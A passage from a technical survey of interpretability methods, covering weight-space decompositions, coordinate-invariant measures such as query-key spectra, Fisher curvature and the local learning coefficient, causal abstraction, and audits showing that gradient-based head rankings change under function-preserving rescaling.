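| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |

VPD's read and write vectors have a similarity of only 0.13 before training, so the trained runs do agree to some extent. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors, so two similarities of about 0.5 give about 0.25. The 0.28 for whole matrices is therefore less worrying than it looks, but ordinary transcoders still agree much better.

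Some disagreement between runs is inevitable when a mechanism has a rank above one. In a toy network with a $2 \times 2$ identity matrix in the middle, any pair of perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$ gives a valid split, because $aa^\top + bb^\top$ is always the identity. Only the sum of the two subcomponents is well defined. Grouping subcomponents that are important at the same tokens should fix this, but it raised the similarity between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping may have missed many higher-rank mechanisms, since Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned it carefully, or the runs may really have found different mechanisms.

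### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

If a subcomponent is a mechanism with a known input and output, researchers should be able to change what it does by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent in the third MLP that is important at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but mostly not at other colons. They replaced its write vector with one that raises the score of the letter "o", to make the model complete emoticons as ":o".

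The edit worked, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the same matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but more on other text. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The comparison probably favors the manual edit, because they chose the task knowing that the model had several subcomponents dedicated to emoticons. But they also used the subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA, which shows one way the decomposition could help when nobody has labeled data.

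### Decomposing only one behavior

Someone who cares about one behavior may not need to decompose the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train on two streams of text in their ICML workshop paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. On the target text, a few subcomponents must perform all the computation. On ordinary text, the remainder $\Delta$ stays fully active and holds every mechanism that the target doesn't use.

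They first applied this to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model. Using about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents that together predicted CSS about as well as the full decomposition. A model built from these alone had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Many of the subcomponents are also used for other kinds of text, so deleting all of them would damage the model's predictions there as well as on CSS.

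Vigouroux and Sharkey studied how a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small completes two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to these lines removed both completions with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the write directions in two pairs of subcomponents and left the read directions unchanged. After the swap, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because training doesn't reward subcomponents for working after a swap. They tried it only on these two pairs, so the result wasn't selected from many attempts.

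The ordinary text in the second stream was essential. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on the two lines alone, the subcomponents reproduced both completions, but deleting any of them badly damaged the model's performance on other text. Activations on two short prompts cover only a small part of activation space, and nothing constrains what the subcomponents do outside it. This casts some doubt on the experiment in which Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Removing one or two rank-one directions from the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport. They checked this edit against 100 other facts, a much smaller test than the 100,000 tokens of ordinary text that Vigouroux and Sharkey used.

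A targeted decomposition also finds different subcomponents from a full one. In the four-layer model, the two import lines need 77 subcomponents in a targeted decomposition but activate 1,708 in the full one. Two mechanisms that always occur together in the target text can merge into one subcomponent. Across seeds, the write vectors of queries and keys agreed less well than other vectors, and Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that a query and a key can drift together and still match. The function-preserving changes inside a head allow this kind of drift. Ablating only the query or only the key should expose the drift, but evidently doesn't do so completely.

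Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for removing knowledge. If a model can do something in two ways, a decomposition needs to capture only one of them to reproduce the model's output, and the pressure to use few subcomponents makes it more likely to leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a token in either of two attention layers, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They saw signs of the same problem for CSS, but not for the import lines.

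### Directions from gradients and curvature

Other methods look for directions in parameter space without splitting up the weights. Chrisman and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). As Christensen and Smith describe it, L3D computes the gradient of a divergence between outputs with respect to the weights for each input, then learns a set of directions so that a few of them can rebuild each gradient. These directions can have a rank above one. Also in 2025, Merullo and colleagues proposed sorting directions in the weights by the curvature of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as one moves away from the trained weights.

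Both approaches handle rotations well but have trouble with rescaling. Suppose a neuron computes $a \cdot \text{relu}(wx)$ and its slope $aw$ is at its best value. The loss then rises fastest when $(a, w)$ changes in the direction $(w, a)$, which is $(0.5, 4)$ for $4 \cdot \text{relu}(0.5x)$. Rewriting the neuron as $2 \cdot \text{relu}(x)$ halves changes to $a$ and doubles changes to $w$, so this direction becomes $(0.25, 8)$. But the steepest direction for the rewritten neuron is $(1, 2)$. The flat direction $(a, -w)$ does carry over, from $(4, -0.5)$ to $(2, -1)$. Curvature can therefore identify which weight changes have no effect, whatever the scale, but a ranking of the other directions depends on how the weights are scaled.

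### Cost, scale and the meaning of "simple"

The most practical objection is that the method takes a lot of compute. By its published dimensions, the transformer that estimates causal importances has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. Nobody has explained how this transformer works, so the method relies on one opaque network to estimate which parts of another are important. Ablation tests check these estimates, but the check is only as good as the search for failures.

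The method may also stop working on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which another was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. With VPD, the success rate was 37 percent for GPT-2 Small but only 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring very small causal importances, which had greatly improved VPD's scores in the four-layer model, didn't help in the larger ones.

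Cao and colleagues tested VPD against their own method, which scored between 57 and 68 percent. VPD also needs careful tuning for each new model, so better settings might have raised its scores. The result is still the best available evidence on how VPD scales, and it is discouraging.

Cao and colleagues' method scales better than VPD partly because it has fewer requirements. It learns a sparse code for the activations and uses each entry of the code to switch one rank-one matrix on or off. These matrices have to reproduce the output of the original matrix, but they don't have to sum to it or tolerate partial ablation, the requirements that tied VPD to the original weights. They show that a transcoder is a special case of this design, so the method may share sparse autoencoders' dependence on seeds and dictionary size.

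Another objection is that VPD treats parts as simple if they have rank one and the model uses them rarely, but neither rank nor frequency measures how complicated a computation is. Rank is a reasonable choice because linear function-preserving changes don't affect it. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues call both measures proxies and say that the field has no principled one. Favoring rarely used parts might also break up a mechanism that operates throughout a text, such as a lasting tendency to deceive. The pair that directs attention to recent tokens shows that constantly active mechanisms can survive, though that pair performs a very simple operation.

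A network also may not have one true set of mechanisms to find. Toy networks do, because researchers built them that way. Bushnaq and colleagues think language models may have many equally faithful decompositions, which could explain the disagreement between seeds. If they are right, a statement like "these subcomponents produce the closing bracket" would be true only relative to one decomposition. An edit made with that decomposition could still work, and researchers could test it directly, but finding no subcomponent for a behavior wouldn't show that the model lacks the behavior.

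## The case for quantities that do not depend on the coordinates

Activation directions and parameter components change when a network's coordinates change. A stricter approach uses only quantities that stay exactly the same, and treats everything else as an artifact of how the network is stored. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, borrow this idea from gauge theory in physics, which replaces fields that depend on a choice of reference frame with combinations that don't. Their paper is a mathematical proposal without experiments, but other researchers have measured several coordinate-independent quantities in trained models.

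### One point for each set of equivalent weights

The neuron $a \cdot \text{relu}(wx)$ with positive $w$ computes the same function at $(a, w) = (4, 0.5)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, because $aw = 2$ in each case. The curve $aw = 2$ is an orbit, the set of all weight settings that function-preserving transformations can reach from one setting. The quotient space has one point for each orbit. In this example each point is a value of the slope $aw$, so the quotient space is a line although the parameter space is two-dimensional. Dong and Cheng call a small weight change vertical if it runs along the orbit. Only the remaining, horizontal part of a change affects the function to first order.

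*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete test of whether two ReLU networks with one hidden layer share an orbit. The test groups the neurons in each network that switch on or off at the same boundary. For each group, it multiplies the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector (including the bias) by the neuron's outgoing weight and adds up the products. Two networks share an orbit exactly when these sums and the leftover linear functions match.

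Both earlier versions of the $2|x|$ network have a sum of 4 at the boundary $x = 0$ and nothing left over. So does

$$4\,\text{relu}(x) - 2\,\text{relu}(x+1) + 2\,\text{relu}(-x-1) + 2 ,$$

which also equals $2|x|$. Here one neuron supplies the entire sum at zero, and the two neurons at $x = -1$ cancel. The invariants locate a bend in the function at zero, where the slope rises by 4. They don't preserve the fact that the original network had one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. That fact would survive if we counted only reordering and rescaling as equivalences, so what remains of a network depends on which transformations one chooses to ignore.

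Measures of similarity between activations can also depend on the coordinates. François and Ravera propose describing a text by the dot products between all its tokens' residual stream vectors. Rotating the stream does not change these dot products, but dot products between a ReLU hidden layer's activations change when a neuron is rescaled. Theiss and colleagues built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of dot products, and networks with different functions whose tables are highly correlated.

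### Query-key and value-output products

The natural invariants of an attention head are its products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. Rotating the residual stream by $O$ still turns $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ into $O M O^\top$, which changes the entries of $M$ but not its eigenvalues or singular values. The singular vectors of $M$ rotate with the stream. The products can therefore locate a computation in a particular head and in particular directions of the stream, but not in individual entries of the query vector.

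Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, studied what the eigenvalues of $M$ reveal. If $M$ is symmetric, two tokens get the same score whichever of them supplies the query, and the eigenvalues are real. The antisymmetric part of $M$ reverses the sign of its contribution when the tokens swap roles, and it can make the eigenvalues complex. Li measured

$$\frac{\sum_r |\operatorname{Im} \lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|},$$

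the share of the eigenvalues' size that is imaginary. Random changes of axes left this share the same to about fourteen decimal places. In GPT-2, random matrices with the same singular values have a share of about 0.61, so a high value alone isn't evidence that a head has learned anything.

Li computed the share in seven models and looked at previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. In the three models with RoPE, the five strongest such heads had a high share compared with the model's other heads, with median percentiles from 79 to 89. In the four models that encode position differently, the medians were between 14 and 26. The two groups' medians do not overlap, but with only seven models this could arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

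The eigenvalues were less useful for predicting the effects of interventions. Removing the antisymmetric part of $M$ from one head in GPT-2 raised the model's loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77, while removing it from most heads had little effect. No spectral measure predicted which heads depended on it. Li also trained small two-layer models with penalties on parts of the spectrum, and all of them still learned the task, though later. A head's spectrum is evidence of the solution training usually finds, but other spectra can support the same ability.

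### The invariant ρ

In November 2026 Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposed a single number for how strongly a RoPE head can respond to position. Write $G(\tau) = W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$ for the head's query-key product at distance $\tau$, including RoPE's rotations $R(\tau)$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal D} \frac{\lVert G(\tau) - G(0) \rVert_F^2}{\lVert G(0) \rVert_F^2}, \qquad \mathcal D = \{1, 2, 4, 8, \dots\},$$

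where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and the distances run up to the model's context length. The distances double each time because RoPE's frequencies are also spaced geometrically.

For a head with a single plane and $W_Q = W_K = I$, a rotation by the angle $\theta$ contributes $2(1 - \cos\theta)$ to the average, which is 0 for no rotation, 1 for 60 degrees and 4 for a half turn. $\rho$ is therefore low for a head that relies on slowly rotating planes and higher for a head that relies on fast ones.

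The rotations and rescalings that RoPE permits within each plane leave every $G(\tau)$ unchanged, and rotating the residual stream preserves the sums of squares, so neither changes $\rho$. Doubling the length of all of a head's queries also leaves $\rho$ unchanged, but it does affect the model by making attention more concentrated. A sharply focused head and a diffuse one can therefore have the same $\rho$.

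Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly each head acts as an induction head. Given a text that contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head looks back to the first occurrence and copies "B". Bento measured this behavior on repeated random sequences, whereas $\rho$ required only the weights:

| Model | Spearman correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie in the |
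|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The sign makes sense because an induction head matches content wherever it occurs. Li independently found that induction heads in GPT-2 have the symmetric kind of product suited to matching content. But $\rho$ is better for narrowing a search than for identifying a head, since the lowest 30 percent in Mistral-7B still includes about 300 of 1,024 heads.

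Bento stresses that $\rho$ measures capacity rather than use. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on position at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input, but a head with high $\rho$ may still ignore position on a given text. The invariance of $\rho$ is also incomplete. Adding the same number to all of a query's scores does not affect the softmax but can change $\rho$, so two heads with identical attention patterns can have different values. Bento expects weight decay to keep such irrelevant terms small during training, but this is not guaranteed.

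Bento applied YaRN, a method that adjusts RoPE so that a model can handle longer texts, to only the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest $\rho$. On short texts, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.63 to 12.92, compared with 19.37 when YaRN changed every head. Changing only half the heads would probably do less damage whichever half was chosen, so the test needs a comparison with a random half.

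### The Fisher metric

The Fisher metric measures a weight change by its effect on the model's outputs. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta + \delta}) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F \delta ,$$

averaged over inputs, where $p_\theta$ is the model's output distribution and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If new coordinates turn $\delta$ into $J\delta$, they turn $F$ into $J^{-\top} F J^{-1}$, and $\delta^\top F \delta$ stays the same. Vertical changes have length zero, so the metric also makes sense on the quotient space.

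For the neuron $a \cdot \text{relu}(wx)$, with suitably scaled inputs and noise, the matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} w^2 & aw \\ aw & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta^\top F \delta = (w\,\delta a + a\,\delta w)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the squared change in slope, so raising the slope by 0.1 has the same length everywhere on the orbit. The entries of $F$, however, change along the orbit. At $(4, 0.5)$ the diagonal entries are 0.25 for $a$ and 16 for $w$, and at $(1, 2)$ they are 4 for $a$ and 1 for $w$. Ranking the weights by diagonal entry would therefore make $w$ more important at the first point and $a$ more important at the second, even though the function is the same.

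*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) attributes such failures to a second metric that researchers usually leave out of their formulas. Finding which weight change of length 1 matters most requires a definition of length, which is usually ordinary distance in the stored coordinates. The answer becomes invariant if that metric transforms along with everything else. The Fisher metric can therefore compare two given weight changes, but it cannot identify the most important direction without a separate definition of which changes are equally large.

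One such standard is to scale a component's whole output by $1 + g$, which means the same thing in all coordinates. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, calculated the resulting curvature for all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, on a task of closing nested brackets. They also calculated the trace of each component's Fisher matrix. This trace depends on the coordinates, but they reduced the dependence by measuring each weight matrix in units of its typical entry.

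Changes in the trace between neighboring checkpoints correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of deleting the component, but almost as strongly, at 0.50, with the median deletion effect across all components. The trace therefore mostly followed a trend of the whole model. The invariant curvature correlated at 0.97 with the component's own deletion effect and only at 0.12 with the shared trend. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this curvature, the trace added almost no information.

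This is a good result for the invariant quantity, but part of it follows almost automatically, because deleting a component means setting $g = -1$ and the curvature describes the same curve near $g = 0$. Measuring the curvature is like slightly ablating a component that the researcher has already chosen, so it has the usual problem that other components can compensate for the change. For example, the eight heads in Pythia's first layer had a joint effect on brackets far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

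### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many weight settings give the same outputs. Its central quantity measures how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of its loss. For small $\epsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

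$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} ,$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate it with two losses that each have two parameters. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disk whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the loss stays low along both axes and $\lambda$ is only ¼. In general, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ if the data pin down all $d$ parameters, and every free direction lowers it. Our single neuron has a strip of good settings around the curve $aw = 2$. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = ½$ at every point of the orbit.

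Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, a larger class than the function-preserving transformations of a transformer. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference gives more posterior probability to the one with the smaller $\lambda$. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to work out which training data would steer a model toward a particular solution.

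But $\lambda$ is a single number for a whole network, so it can show that a model became more complex at some point in training but not which part did. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) addresses this by varying only one component's weights and measuring the loss on a chosen kind of text. In a small transformer, the coefficients of different attention heads followed similar curves early in training, then diverged by type of head.

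Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, go a step further with susceptibilities, which measure how a component's part of the loss responds to a slight shift in the data, such as adding more computer code. Suppose we draw random weight settings near the trained ones, favoring those with low loss. Let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only component $C$ takes its new weights, and let $\Delta L$ be the difference between the loss on the added data and the ordinary loss. The susceptibility is then

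$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L) .$$

One can also calculate it for a single token. Once the component's average is subtracted, a negative value means that weight changes that damage the component also make the token less likely, so the component probably helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses the token.

Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, and patterns in the resulting table separated the induction heads from the others. A single pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second, so little variance was left to make finer distinctions between heads. Susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with the effects of ablating the same heads, so they measure something different and can't replace an ablation.

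In all this work, researchers choose a part of the model before they measure it. Baker and colleagues define a component as any chosen subset of the weights. This causes no problem for an attention head, because the symmetries mix a head's weights only with each other. If someone chose 100 individual weights instead, a rotation of the residual stream would mix them with many others, and the coefficient for those 100 positions would change. The invariant quantity only measures a part that someone has already chosen, so researchers need another way to choose it.

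In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) tried to use the same theory to identify the network's parts themselves. Their Interaction Basis is a set of axes for each layer's activations that certain redundancies in the weights cannot affect. They give some evidence that parts of the network interact more sparsely in this basis.

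### Invariance of the estimate

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ for a real network, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. Lau and colleagues draw weight settings $w$ near the trained ones $w^*$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big( -n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - w^* \rVert^2 \Big)$$

and use the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$, as the estimate. Here $n$ is the number of data points, $\beta$ sets how strongly sampling favors a low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples nearby. The second term uses ordinary distance in the stored coordinates, so the coordinates come back in.

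Ji and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this matters. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures $\mu_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{\kappa \mu_i}{1 + \kappa \mu_i}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\beta}{\gamma} .$$

The neuron has one nonzero curvature, $a^2 + w^2$, which is 16.25 at $(4, 0.5)$ and 5 at $(2, 1)$. Two equivalent neurons then get these estimates:

| $\kappa$ | Estimate at $(4, 0.5)$ | Estimate at $(2, 1)$ |
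|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The invariance holds only when $\kappa$ is large enough to count every constrained direction fully. Ji and colleagues found no such value for Pythia-1B. The model's curvatures decline without a gap, so the quadratic part of the estimate kept growing with $\kappa$ across the range they tested. Any estimate reported for this model therefore depends on the researcher's choice of $\kappa$.

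Sampling is a further problem because it also depends on the coordinates. The standard method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each weight. Lau and colleagues tested it on a ReLU network whose layers they had rescaled by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed constant only after they set a separate step size for each layer by hand, using the rescaling factor they already knew. Without this correction, the steps would have had to be impractically small. Samplers that adapt the step size of each weight could make the correction automatically, but rotating the axes would change their behavior for the same reason it changes Adam's.

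In Pythia-1B, standard SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained model. When the penalty on distance was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the penalty. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the SGLD estimate is probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even with unlimited samples. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, found that estimates vary more at the most degenerate weight settings, which the theory was made for.

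Comparisons between components may still be reliable when the absolute numbers aren't. At the end of Pythia-1B's training, Ji and colleagues' estimates ranked the 144 components much as deleting them did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, then look for parts of the network's activations that play the role of the algorithm's variables. A standard test task asks whether two statements, "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" and "$x_3$ equals $x_4$", are both true or both false. The obvious algorithm checks whether each equality holds and then compares the results.

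To test this, researchers choose an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, and assign some of these numbers to each variable. They run the network on one input, replace the numbers for the first equality with those from a second input, convert the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$ and run the remaining layers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

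The set of allowed maps $\varphi$ determines which coordinate changes leave the result unchanged. If $\varphi$ must be the identity, each variable has to correspond to a group of neurons, and a rotation can destroy a perfect match. If $\varphi$ can be any rotation, as in distributed alignment search, rotating the residual stream by $Q$ does not change the result, because $\varphi(Q^\top h)$ fits the rotated network exactly as well as $\varphi(h)$ fits the original.

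Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\varphi$ may be any invertible function, then under mild conditions any network matches any algorithm for the task that is small enough to fit in it. The conditions are that the network solves the task, each layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, and each output is reachable from every layer. Roughly, each input produces a distinct activation, so a complicated enough map can relabel the activations with whatever values the algorithm requires.

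The result also appears in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. These models could not do the name-completion task from the earlier patching experiments, but the maps still reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out examples. In a small network trained on the equality task, rotations gave clearly lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looks like information about where the network computes the equalities. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location.

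The argument from symmetry does not require nonlinear maps, since rotations already account for every linear coordinate change in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. A researcher can therefore reject both neurons as units and nonlinear maps, but rejecting nonlinear maps requires separate evidence that the model stores the variable linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features, making it look as if the network has a variable that it lacks. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

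*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It holds that a network that matches an algorithm under an arbitrary map does implement it, but only in a minimal sense. This resembles older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. A good explanation must also help researchers predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried. If a network compares two equalities, the same variable should work when the task switches from shapes and faces to arrows. A map that merely relabels known activations gives no reason to expect this.

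The reply cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether language models would answer correctly on changed versions of a task, where other methods could fail. On this view, researchers have to justify their claims with new predictions rather than with their choice of map, and they can make such predictions whether they name neurons or use rotations.

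## Does rewriting a model in other coordinates change the conclusions drawn from it?

Critics of parameter coordinates argue that an arbitrary choice of coordinates distorts decisions such as which attention heads to delete. Defenders reply that researchers analyze the parameters that training produces, and if those all lie close to one sensible choice, the harmful rewritings never come up in practice. Researchers can test this by rewriting a trained model's parameters without changing its function and repeating the analysis.

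### The dispute over sharp minima

The same problem arose in an earlier dispute about why networks work well on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum, a wide region of weight settings with nearly the same low loss. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that a minimum of a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ makes the loss curve $\alpha^2$ times less along the first layer's weights and $\alpha^2$ times more along the second's. For example, the neuron $a \cdot \text{relu}(wx)$ with a slope of 2 has a curvature of 5 at $(a, w) = (2, 1)$ and about 40,000 at $(200, 0.01)$, but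 both versions compute the same function and so generalize equally well. Measuring flatness by volume fails in the opposite way. The strip of good settings around the curve $aw = 2$ has infinite area, so every minimum counts as perfectly flat.

These results discredited particular measures of flatness, but the idea survived in modified form. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. For our neuron, the curvature with respect to $a$ is $w^2$, and multiplying it by $a^2$ gives 4 in every version. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) removes the function-preserving symmetries before defining flatness. It then proves results linking the stability of training to flatness in this sense, and this flatness to generalization.

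### Kim's audit and the ranking theorem

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applied the same reasoning to decisions based on gradients. People often assume that a part of a network matters more if the loss has a larger gradient with respect to its weights. Pruning methods that rely on this assumption delete the parts with the smallest gradients to make a model smaller.

Kim's audit first rewrites the model in different coordinates that preserve its function exactly. It runs both versions on the same inputs and rejects the test if the outputs differ by more than rounding error. It then computes the gradient scores in both versions and compares the rankings, then the decisions that depend on them. Finally, it repeats the comparison with a score that the rewriting should not affect.

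Most of the audits multiply a head's query weights by a number $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$, or do the same to its values and outputs. The gradients scale the opposite way. If $q$ and $k$ are the lengths of the query and key gradients before the change, the head's score afterwards is

$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{q^2}{c^2} + k^2 c^2} .$$

This expression takes every value from $\sqrt{2qk}$ upwards. Each head has its own $c$, so one can assign the heads target scores in any order, all above the largest of their minimum scores, and choose each $c$ to reach its target. This proves Kim's theorem that, if all the gradients are nonzero, then for any ranking of the heads, some version of the same function produces it.

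Suppose head 1 has gradients of length 3 and 4, and both of head 2's gradients have length 1. We leave head 1 alone and rescale head 2:

| Scale of head 2 | Score of head 1 | Score of head 2 | Head ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.00 | 2 |

The model's outputs are the same in all three rows. The theorem shows which rankings are possible, but not how likely they are. Scales between ½ and 2 can at most halve or double a score, so they can only swap heads whose scores were within a factor of four of each other. On a trained DistilBERT model, Kim reversed the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer, which required scales ranging from 0.159 to 4.53.

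### What changed in trained models

Kim ran 66 audits on single layers of four kinds of text classifier, with scales from 0.125 to 10. In the median audit, only one of the three highest-ranked heads was still in the top three after rewriting, an overlap of 1/3. Picking three of the twelve heads at random each time would give the same median. The raw scores still kept some information, since the average overlap in a larger set of runs on DistilBERT was 0.51 under equally strong rescaling, compared with 0.25 by chance.

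When Kim instead ranked heads by how much deleting them changed the model's outputs, the top three were the same in both versions in all 66 audits. Apart from rounding differences, this was guaranteed, because deleting a head removes the same contribution from both versions. The match confirms that Kim rewrote the models correctly, but it is not evidence that this method picks the right heads.

The most striking result comes from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18 percent accuracy. Kim ranked all 144 attention heads by gradient in each coordinate system and listed the lowest 22 from each ranking. The two lists shared 18 heads. Deleting the heads on one list reduced accuracy to 50.92 percent, about chance, while deleting those on the other left it at 94.84 percent.

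This was the largest gap in 14 such audits. The bad list came from the model as released and included every head in the final layer. The list from the rewritten model left out two of those heads. For this score, the coordinates produced by training were a worse choice than the rewritten ones.

Kim found similar disagreement in language models. The median overlap was again 1/3 in two sizes of GPT-2 and 1/2 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In TinyLlama's gated MLPs, about a third of the 128 highest-ranked neurons stayed in the top 128, far more than expected by chance among 5,632 neurons. Rewriting the model also affected private training, which shortens gradients above a certain length to limit any one example's influence on the model. It changed whether the gradient exceeded that length for a median of 20.8 percent of examples.

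All these failures concern the plain length of a parameter gradient. Many other scores don't change under rescaling because they multiply a gradient by the weight or activation it belongs to, as the neuron attribution of Arora and colleagues does. Gradients with respect to the input don't change either, as Kim confirmed on an image model. The audit is therefore strong evidence against scores based on the plain length of a parameter gradient, but much of interpretability doesn't use them.

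### Three remedies, and why agreement is not enough

The simplest remedy is to balance the model before measuring anything, by rescaling each pair of weight blocks until both have the same size. All rescaled versions of a model then become the same balanced model. For example, the neurons $(4, 0.5)$ and $(1, 2)$ both become $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$.

Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and scores each weight block by multiplying its size by the length of its gradient. Kim calls this product a path-normalized score, and rescaling doesn't affect it. Both remedies gave identical top-three lists in all 66 audits, but neither is designed to handle a general change of axes inside a head.

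For that case, Kim derives a quotient score. Take a product $M = BA$, such as a head's value-output product. We can replace $B$ with $BG$ and $A$ with $G^{-1}A$ for any invertible $G$ without changing $M$. Let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$ itself, and let $\Pi_B$ and $\Pi_A$ be the projections onto the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$. The score is

$$\lVert \Pi_B Z + Z \Pi_A - \Pi_B Z \Pi_A \rVert_F ,$$

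the length of the part of $Z$ that changes to $B$ and $A$ can follow while the rank of $M$ stays fixed. None of the three matrices depends on $G$. If $M$ is a single number, like the slope $aw$ of our neuron, the score is just the size of the derivative with respect to that slope.

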